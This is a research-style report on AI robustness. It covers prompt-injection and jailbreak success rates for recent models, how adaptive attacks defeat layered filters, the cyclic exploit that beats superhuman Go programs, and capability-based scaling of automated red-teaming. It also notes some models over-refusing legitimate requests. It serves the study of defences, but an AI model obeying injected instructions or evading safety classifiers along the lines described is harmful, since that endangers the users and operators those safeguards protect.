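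Deciding early is reasonable when the request is obvious, but turning reasoning on didn't improve the decisions overall. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same result with or without it. Three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more of both. This fits the flat results for harmful requests in the two earlier studies. It is weaker evidence about planted instructions, which the model can compare with a separate task.

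### Results for current models

Reasoning brings small or inconsistent gains against prompt injection in recent models, although this should be a favourable case for it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares three models with reasoning on and off. Attackers made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios, and 10 in each of 129 browser scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards, first with reasoning and then without it.

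| Setting | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% / 0.41% | 7.03% / 17.44% | 0.31% / 0.29% |
| Computer use | 0.54% / 0.39% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 2.25% / 6.04% |
| Browser use | 3.70% / 4.30% | 31.5% / 17.8% | 0.93% / 1.01% |

Reasoning made attacks less successful in four of the nine comparisons and more successful in five. Only three differences exceed one percentage point, and in one of those, for Opus 4.8 in the browser, attacks succeeded more often with reasoning. These models act through tools, so harmful actions during reasoning could explain that result, but Anthropic doesn't report when the actions occurred. In every setting, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 made more difference than turning reasoning on or off.

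*Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra as an agent at three levels of reasoning effort. A single injection attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. Success fell as effort rose, as OpenAI found in 2025, though it stayed far from zero. But on tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub, single attempts succeeded most often at high effort.

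Reasoning didn't help models recognise attacks on other models either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used language models to flag malicious prompts. With reasoning on, every model did worse on a score that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. The test allowed only a little reasoning, 1,024 tokens or the "low" setting, so longer reasoning might do better.

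### Paying once or paying for every query

A developer pays for adversarial training once and for longer reasoning on every query. To compare the two, Ehghaghi and colleagues' compute estimates are useful. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOPs per token of reasoning and, with the backward pass, about 6N per token in training. Suppose that pretraining covers D tokens, adversarial training takes a fraction f of pretraining compute, and longer reasoning adds r tokens per query. The two cost the same after Q queries, where

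Q = 6NDf / (2Nr) = 3fD / r

The size of the model cancels out. For r, 1,000 tokens is realistic. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that models allowed 8,192 reasoning tokens used an average of between 590 and 1,611 on multiple-choice questions. With r = 1,000 and D = 10 trillion, the results are:

| Adversarial training, as a share of pretraining compute | Queries at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.001%, the level that greatly helped FAR.AI's spam filters | 300,000 |
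| 0.1% | 30 million |
| 1% | 300 million |

A service with 10 million queries a day would reach the lowest figure within an hour and the highest in a month. For a heavily used model, adversarial training therefore takes much less computation than reasoning if it gives the same protection. It often won't, because it protects best against attacks similar to those used in training. Reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training can make them worse. A developer who already uses reasoning to get better answers gets any added robustness without extra computation.

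Developers can also save long reasoning for risky queries. If only 1% of queries need it, the costs become equal after 100 times as many queries. But this approach requires identifying the risky queries, and some products must respond too quickly for long reasoning. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) studies models that choose actions on web pages without a reasoning stage so that they can respond quickly.

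Using computation for both fine-tuning and reasoning at the time of use can work better than using it for only one. McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL on a single machine with four GPUs, processing about 108,000 images for the version they feature. This small amount of fine-tuning made later reasoning tokens more useful against altered images.

Longer reasoning also makes each attempt more expensive for an attacker. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that AI providers now sell reasoning as an adjustable setting, and OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, so anyone attacking its models through the paid service pays for them. But ordinary users pay too. Suppose a query at the highest reasoning level in OpenAI's human test costs ten times as much as one at the lowest. Because the attack also takes twice as many attempts, each success costs the attacker about twenty times as much.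 Legitimate queries cost ten times as much too, so a successful attack becomes only about twice as expensive relative to a normal query.

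## Superhuman Go programs under attack

Programs that play the board game Go also use computation before they act, by searching through possible sequences of moves. They are a good test of whether great ability makes a system robust. When an attack fools an image classifier or a chatbot, the model may not be good enough at its task yet. That explanation is much less plausible for a program that plays far better than any person.

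In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives other reasons why Go should favour the defender. The attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn. Accuracy and robustness need not conflict, because a program that is harder to exploit is a better player. Strong Go programs also learn by playing against an opponent that tries to win, usually a copy of themselves. Under ideal conditions, this self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

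### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and evaluates each new position with the network. When it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

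V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined after move c, P(c) is the probability the network assigns to c, n(c) is the number of positions examined after c, N is the total for all moves, and α is a constant. With α = 1 and N = 100, the second term is 3 for an untried move with a probability of 30%, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.1%. The search may therefore go a long time without trying a move if the network assigns it a low probability. In training, KataGo plays against itself, and the network learns to match the moves the search chooses and to predict the winner.

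The program's strength depends on how many positions it examines per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that, without search, the June 2022 version played like a weak professional. With 512 positions per move, they estimated that it was more than 600 Elo points above the best human player, a gap at which the stronger side wins about 97% of games.

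### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights, and KataGo did not change during the attack. The adversary's network had about 1 million parameters, compared with about 47 million in KataGo's.

The adversary started with random weights, played games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough, and later increased KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 positions per move.

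The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules used in KataGo's training, the game ends when both players pass, and stones that people would agree to remove as dead still count. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed while they were still on the board. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, but it lost by 86.

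This exploit won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but it failed against modest search. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the adversary won 15% of games. A version that used more compute to simulate KataGo's search as well won 88% at eight positions but only 8% at 16, and neither version worked at 32 positions. A hand-written rule against early passing also stopped the exploit completely.

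The researchers then trained a new adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, and it found a much more durable weakness, the cyclic exploit. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that form a closed loop. The adversary gradually surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, which decides the game. An amateur would see the danger and capture the small group inside the loop in time. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

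The cyclic adversary won all 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo without search and 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 processor), or 14.0% of the computation the researchers estimated was used to train KataGo. An earlier version that had used 7.6% won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation, which lowers the 14.0% to 10%.

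Repeating KataGo's whole training would produce an opponent that wins half its games against KataGo. The adversary wins nearly every game and was trained with a tenth of the computation. Yet it loses to human amateurs, and over more than 2,300 games on KGS, an online Go server, it ranked at about the level of a novice. The researchers had therefore not found a far more efficient way to train a strong player, and the adversary must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

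### Search as a defence

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the cyclic adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo examined 1 million positions per move and 72% when it examined 10 million. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at 10 million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Examining 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

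To see whether search improves KataGo's judgement, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost while examining 1,600 positions per move. In each game, the expert found the last point at which KataGo could still have won. When KataGo examined 500,000 positions instead, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten cases. But in all five positions taken from games that it had lost while examining 1 million positions per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after examining 1 billion. These were hard cases, since KataGo had already lost those games.

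Search helps so little because it relies on the network's evaluations. If the network misjudges the loop in every position before the capture, the search has to reach the capture to detect the danger. If five moves are plausible at each step, looking six moves ahead means examining about 16,000 positions, and looking eight ahead means examining about 390,000.

The adversary also adapted to stronger search. In 25 games from an earlier stage of its training, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. In 25 games from after it had trained against more search, the average was 8.4 moves. Tseng and colleagues found the same problem with later versions. A program needed a larger increase in search to start beating the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed.

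### Other programs and human attackers

The cyclic adversary also beat programs it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although its search used KataGo's network to predict their replies. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

People can use the exploit more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would beat almost any opponent, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each examined 100,000 positions per move. Other players have used the exploit against ELF OpenGo,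 FineArt and Sai.

The weakness is therefore a general pattern that several programs share, rather than a memorised sequence of moves that works against only one network. An attacker could find such a weakness in an open-source system and use it against a closed one.

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate exploitability*, found a different exploit in a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. They trained an opponent that led AlphaZero into positions it misjudged. According to Wang and colleagues, this opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero examined 800 positions per move. Wang and colleagues could not establish whether that copy was superhuman, and their estimates of its strength range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than the best human.

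### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained new adversaries against each defended program. In the table, the computation for each adversary includes the computation used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| Program under attack | Type of attack | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the program's | Positions the program examined per move | Games won by the adversary |
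|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on adversarial positions | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| The same program | Cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, adversary from the last round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
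| The same program | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

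Tseng and colleagues repeated this against later versions of KataGo, which had trained on far more adversarial positions. One new adversary used a "gift" attack, which involves no loop. It leads KataGo to give up two stones in a position where it would need to recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that move. The attack became much less effective when KataGo examined more than about 1,000 positions per move.

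Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 positions per move, and the December cyclic adversary's success at 4,096 positions had dropped from 65% to 3%. But after another 293 GPU-days of training, an older adversary beat the May version with a larger loop. The extra training used 0.7% of the computation used to train the May version, though it built on more than 3,000 GPU-days of earlier attack training.

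The researchers next alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the defence stage, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But the last adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 42% when it searched 65,536.

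Over the nine rounds, the defence stages took 282 GPU-days and the attack stages 5,114, about 18 times as many. Fixing a known attack takes relatively little compute, but a defender who wants to find attacks first must also run the attack stages. The training also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 positions per move, the original program beat the defended one in 66% of games, although the rules of Go don't require a trade-off between strength and robustness.

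This defence did help against new adversaries trained without access to the intermediate versions. Two of them won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only about 5% when it examined 4,096. More training might have improved them, since the original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against strong search.

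KataGo is a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails for large loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned entirely from games against itself and reached roughly the level of the best human players when it examined 32,768 positions per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

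The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program without further training, and an adapted version won 78%. The adaptation alone took 73% as much computation as training the transformer. But the attack's success makes it unlikely that convolution causes the weakness. A much deeper transformer might still do better.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports better results for a network that mixes the two designs. In tests based on 24 of the original adversary's games, the mixed network reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. These results may overstate the protection because the tests did not include a new adversary trained against the mixed network. KataGo's own defences also looked strong until researchers tried new attacks on them.

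All three defences made attacks harder. FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, notes that finding new attacks took more computation than it did against undefended KataGo. KataGo has changed since these tests. According to its training site, a new network appeared in March 2026, trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). In April, the project began using a larger network for self-play. The win rates from 2022 to 2024 don't show how well these networks would resist a new attack.

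### Stronger play and greater vulnerability

Tseng and colleagues also tested versions of the transformer saved throughout training against the original adversary. The transformer became more vulnerable as it became stronger at Go, and so did a convolutional network trained for comparison. At the same playing strength, the transformer may have been slightly more robust.

Part of this trend may reflect the way weak programs play. Wang and colleagues noticed that a very early version of KataGo often escaped their later attacks by making unnecessary defensive moves, though it showed no sign of understanding the trap. Stronger programs leave out such moves, which waste turns against normal opponents, so they lose some accidental protection, and their greater skill did not remove the weakness.

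### What goes wrong inside the network

David Wu suggested that the network miscounts liberties when a group forms a loop. To judge a group, the network has to combine information from all the group's stones. In a loop, that information can travel back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. It might then judge a loop with three liberties to be as safe as a group with six or nine.

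Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing pairs of almost identical positions. One position had a complete loop, and in the other they had broken it by swapping or moving one or two stones, without changing which groups were safe or which move was best. KataGo's network computes 256 maps of the board in each main layer, and in layer 26, two or three of them differed across the whole board between the two positions. The difference disappeared in a control test where the loop was already broken in both positions.

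Training on adversarial positions changed the same maps, which is further evidence that they are linked to the weakness. But the researchers don't think the maps are necessarily its root cause, because adversarial training changed the network's behaviour starting earlier, at about layer 21. The experiment shows where in the network the error becomes visible, but it doesn't directly test Wu's explanation.

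The transformer makes a similar mistake. Tseng and colleagues set up a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. After examining 512 positions, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the loop, its estimate for White dropped to 1.7%.

Self-play may explain why training doesn't correct this error. Loops are rare in normal games, and if both copies of a program misjudge them, neither learns to exploit the other's mistake. Timbers and colleagues guessed that their own attack worked because AlphaZero had seen similar boards only early in training and had since forgotten how to judge them.

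But a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the defended versions of KataGo were trained on many loops. They learned to handle loops that resembled their training examples but still failed when the adversary changed the loop's size or the shape of the stones inside it, whereas a person who understands one version of the trap can avoid nearly all of them.

### What the Go results imply for other systems

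KataGo is a clear counterexample to the claim that a system with superhuman average performance will also be robust. It was vulnerable even though it had also trained against an opponent, used search, and faced only a narrow set of permitted attacks. But one counterexample doesn't show how common such failures are, and more general systems might avoid them.

One objection is that the researchers found only one serious flaw. Every attack that still won often when KataGo examined 4,096 or more positions per move involved a loop. The passing and gift exploits failed when it searched more. If developers could teach KataGo to judge loops correctly, it might withstand every attack these methods have found.

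KataGo's history partly supports this view. Go programs used to misjudge ladders, which are long chases across the board that beginners learn to read. Wu solved the problem by adding a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's inputs. But a developer can only do this for a known weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited its trouble with loops before their attack. Even after the weakness became known, 17 months of targeted training did not remove it.

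Another objection is that the problem comes from self-play, which is not how most AI systems learn. All the Go programs in these studies learned, or probably learned, by self-play, so the results can't separate the effects of self-play from those of neural networks in general. Earlier work by Gleave and others found similar exploits in simulated humanoid robots trained by self-play, so the problem isn't confined to Go. But image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial inputs even though they don't learn by self-play, so avoiding self-play would not be enough to make a system robust.

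A better test would use a strong Go program trained either against a varied population of opponents or with the methods that produced strong poker and Stratego programs. Tseng and colleagues suggest both approaches but did not test them.

Attacking chess programs would help to test both objections. Strong chess programs can use similar self-play and search, but chess has no groups of stones to surround, so the same flaw could not occur. A comparable exploit in chess would show that the problem extends beyond loops. Wang and colleagues left other games to future work and acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. A failed attack on a chess program would be hard to interpret, because the Go attack also seemed to be failing for much of its training.

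Programs do seem to become more robust when they play almost perfectly. On boards smaller than 11 by 11, none of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won with a loop or a gift. KataGo's developer considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, so there may be few mistakes left to exploit. Full-size Go is far from solved, even by KataGo, and the researchers expect complex real-world tasks to be far from solved too.

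The attacks also depended on conditions that a developer could change. The cyclic adversary trained for about a million games against a program that never learned from its losses. An online service could limit the number of games, or update its program if the program starts losing in unusual ways. Limiting games would not have stopped Pelrine, who studied the attack on one program and then beat another within a few games.

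## Stronger attackers and the record of deployed models

The adversary that beat KataGo played ordinary Go like a novice, but it could practise against the same program for about a million games. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually has far fewer attempts, has no access to the weights, and must judge from each answer what to try next, so the attacker's ability should matter more. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters by having language models attack one another.

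### Measuring the capability gap

The researchers took 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, removed their safety training so that they would not refuse to take part, and used them as attackers. The 29 targets kept their safety training and included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs. In each pair, the attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a separate model judged the answers. The researchers tried up to four published attack methods and kept the best result. The attack success rate for a pair is the share of the 50 requests on which at least one attempt worked. Access to the closed models cost about $2,000.

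To measure capability, they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from physics to psychology. They converted each score s, written as a fraction, with the logit function:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The capability gap is the attacker's score minus the target's, with both converted to the logit scale, so it is negative when the target is stronger. Subtracting the raw scores would treat a rise from 20% to 30% as equal to a rise from 89% to 99%. On the logit scale, the first rise is 0.54 and the second is 2.50, which reflects how much harder it is to remove the last errors.

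For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line relating the gap to the logit of the attack success rate. The median line was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

For a gap of zero, this gives a success rate of 31%. If an attacker scoring 62%, the best result among the open attackers, faces a target scoring 80%, the converted scores are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.34, or a success rate of about 9%. If the two models swap roles, the gap is +0.90 and the predicted rate is 68%.

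### How well the curve predicts

An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the best attacker's, then quickly once it was higher. A fitted curve explained 83% of the variation between targets, but only after Panfilov and colleagues left out four early Llama models.

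Those four models were much more robust than one would expect from their exam scores, even against far stronger attackers. Three belong to the Llama 2 family, which is known for refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the fourth seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models were closer to the general trend. Developers can evidently make a model harder to attack without making it more capable, at least if users will tolerate more refusals.

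To test the curve on unseen pairs, the researchers fitted it to targets from the Qwen2.5 family and applied it to closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. The predictions matched the measured success rates closely. But all of these targets were more capable than every attacker, so the test doesn't show whether the curve works for strong attackers. The curve for Llama 3 also gives lower success rates at the same capability gap, so forecasting a new model's robustness would require knowing in advance which family's safety training it resembles.

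The formula is also least certain for very large gaps. It predicts a success rate of about 0.1% at a gap of −3.5, but the measurements beyond that point show only that success was at most 20%.

Forecasting with the curve also assumes that newer targets have the same protection as older ones, apart from the effect of their greater capability. This assumption is needed because the slope of 1.73 comes from comparing different attackers against the same target, while a forecast keeps the attacker the same and changes the target. Better safety training would lower the constant, −0.79. If it fell to −3, for instance, an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on 5% of requests instead of 31%.

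### Human testers and equally capable models

Panfilov and colleagues represented a skilled human by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. With that score, the formula predicts:

| Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success rate for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

If this is right, developers who rely on human testers will find fewer weaknesses as their models improve, even if the weaknesses remain. An attacker who uses a model as capable as the target would still succeed on 31% of requests, however capable the two models are. Panfilov and colleagues therefore expect automated attacks to become the main way of testing models.

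A model already in use becomes more vulnerable over time, because its own score stays fixed while attackers get access to better models. The target scoring 62% in the earlier example was as capable as the best open attacker in the study, but an attacker scoring 80% would succeed against it on 68% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest their existing models whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

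The forecast for humans is much less reliable than the comparison between models. An exam score is a crude measure of skill at attacking, and the attackers that did best in the study tended to be strong in social sciences such as psychology rather than in technical subjects. People can also reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request, which the test did not allow because each request started afresh. The predictions are also very sensitive to small differences in score near the top of the exam. If a target's score rises from 95% to 96%, the human's predicted success rate drops from 11% to 7%.

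The formula also describes only how hard it is to find an attack. Someone with little skill can copy a method that an expert or a stronger model has published.

### Why reported robustness is often too high

Better attack methods succeed more often against the same model, so a model's measured robustness depends on who tests it and how. Developers often test a defence only on a fixed collection of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences it examined, many of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

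Defences made of several filters can be especially easy to overestimate. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that both filters miss, so the errors are no longer unrelated. FAR.AI's *News* page summarises a 2025 test of layered filters on requests that could lead to a catastrophe. Conventional attacks never succeeded, but an attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time.

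A similar problem affects the most widely quoted benchmark for prompt injection. The security firm Gray Swan built it with AI companies and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios in which an agent could, for example, leak private data or make an unintended payment. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on many models.

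Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because participants tailored many of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but each of these models faces attacks developed against other models. Someone who tailored an attack to one of them would probably succeed more often, so the published success rates are best read as lower limits.

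### One attempt and many

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, this is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100.

Repeated attacks on a model are not independent, as results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan test. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

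Success probably grew more slowly because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The attacker would succeed in an average of 5% of scenarios with one attempt, about 33% with 10 and nearly 50% with 100, and could never exceed 50%. The single-attempt rate, or a multiple of it, is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

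An average over many attempts doesn't show how the successes were distributed across scenarios. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on in 14 computer-use scenarios, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. Those successes could all have come from a single scenario, which would give the developer a specific fault to fix. They could also have come from nearly every scenario, about one each, which would mean that a patient attacker could succeed almost anywhere.

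The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the kind of attack. A person asking a chatbot for help with a weapon must work through accounts that the developer can watch and close. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, closing the account after 10 attempts keeps the chance of success at about 10%, compared with 63% after 100 attempts. An attacker who hides instructions in an email can easily send it to a thousand inboxes. If the AI assistant reading each inbox has a 1% chance of following the instructions, about ten assistants would follow them, and the attacker may need only one.

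### Resistance to hidden instructions

The published results for Anthropic's models show large improvements between late 2025 and mid-2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 and the models compared with it come from The Decoder. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has extra filters against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

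| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Using a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's competition-based benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
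| Fable 5 (June 2026) | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The rows aren't all directly comparable, because the tests differ. The fairest comparison is within the benchmark, where Opus 5 was less than half as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. In computer use, with reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6, while 7.1% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 5. Part of this decline could come from changes in the scenarios or the attacks.

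The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the coding test, but attacks usually succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen. The percentages for the screen test match 11 failures out of 14 without the added safeguards and 8 out of 14 with them, and Anthropic used 14 computer-use scenarios in July. If the February test also had 14, the safeguards protected only three more scenarios from an attacker with 200 attempts.

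Progress has continued since July. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and describes it as its most robust model so far on the benchmark, which by then had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

A new model can improve against one collection of attacks and get worse against another, so a single benchmark is weak evidence of general improvement. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, discusses safety regressions in Mythos 5 and says that the model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8.

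### Resistance to harmful requests

Refusals of harmful requests show no comparable improvement. Anthropic tested whether four recent models would refuse harmful requests made without any attempt to trick the models, and whether they would refuse malicious tasks when working as agents. The tests left out the additional filters that protect Anthropic's products. The agent results for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from the Mythos versions, which have the same weights.

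| Model | Harmless answers, no system prompt | Harmless answers on claude.ai | Malicious coding tasks refused | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 90.7% | 84.7% |
| Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 90.7% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 83.6% | 93.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 90.3% | 85.7% |

Fable 5.1 outperforms Fable 5 on most tests of ability, but it gave harmful answers more often when it had no system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before each conversation. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 mostly because of questions about illegal drugs, where it refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Anthropic also says its grading is deliberately strict. Adding the system prompt used on claude.ai reduced the share of harmful answers from 5.3% to 0.5%, a larger difference than that between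 any two models in the table.

Opus 5.5 is a clearer case. It matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many tests of ability, yet in Anthropic's comparison, again run without the product filters, it refused malicious agent tasks at the lowest rate of any model. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Sonnet 5 had moved in the other direction, with Anthropic reporting that it refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. Developers seem to adjust how readily a model refuses from one model to the next, and this doesn't automatically increase with ability.

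Outside experts have tested the complete product, with filters, more aggressively. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws. According to Anthropic, the testers found no universal jailbreak and obtained no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did produce a working exploit, but a less capable second model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well on their own. Whether those sessions count as failures depends mainly on this expectation, for which Anthropic reports no test.

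A second company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained answers to none of 100 harmful questions and to two of 100 questions that could serve either good or bad purposes. Its true success rate on harmful questions could still be above zero, because a rate of 3% would produce a result of 0 out of 100 about one time in twenty.

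Claims that an attack succeeded also need checking. After the launch of Fable 5, a researcher said they had broken its safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging a challenge to its own product, so an independent review would have been stronger evidence.

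### What the filters add

Tests of Fable 5.1 as a product measure both the model and the separate classifiers that read requests and answers, which can block them even when the model would have complied. In Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests, these classifiers caught essentially all of the examples, whereas the model without them refused about 90% of malicious coding tasks. The two tests used different requests, but together they suggest that the classifiers account for much of the product's resistance to misuse. But the classifier test used a fixed set of examples, and attackers who adapt might get past the classifiers more often.

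The same is partly true of prompt injection. Without added safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 when it used a browser with reasoning on. The Decoder reports a success rate of zero across the 129 browser scenarios, a figure that must include the safeguards. But the larger change since early 2026 has been in the models. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer, added safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, while later models resisted far more attempts without added safeguards.

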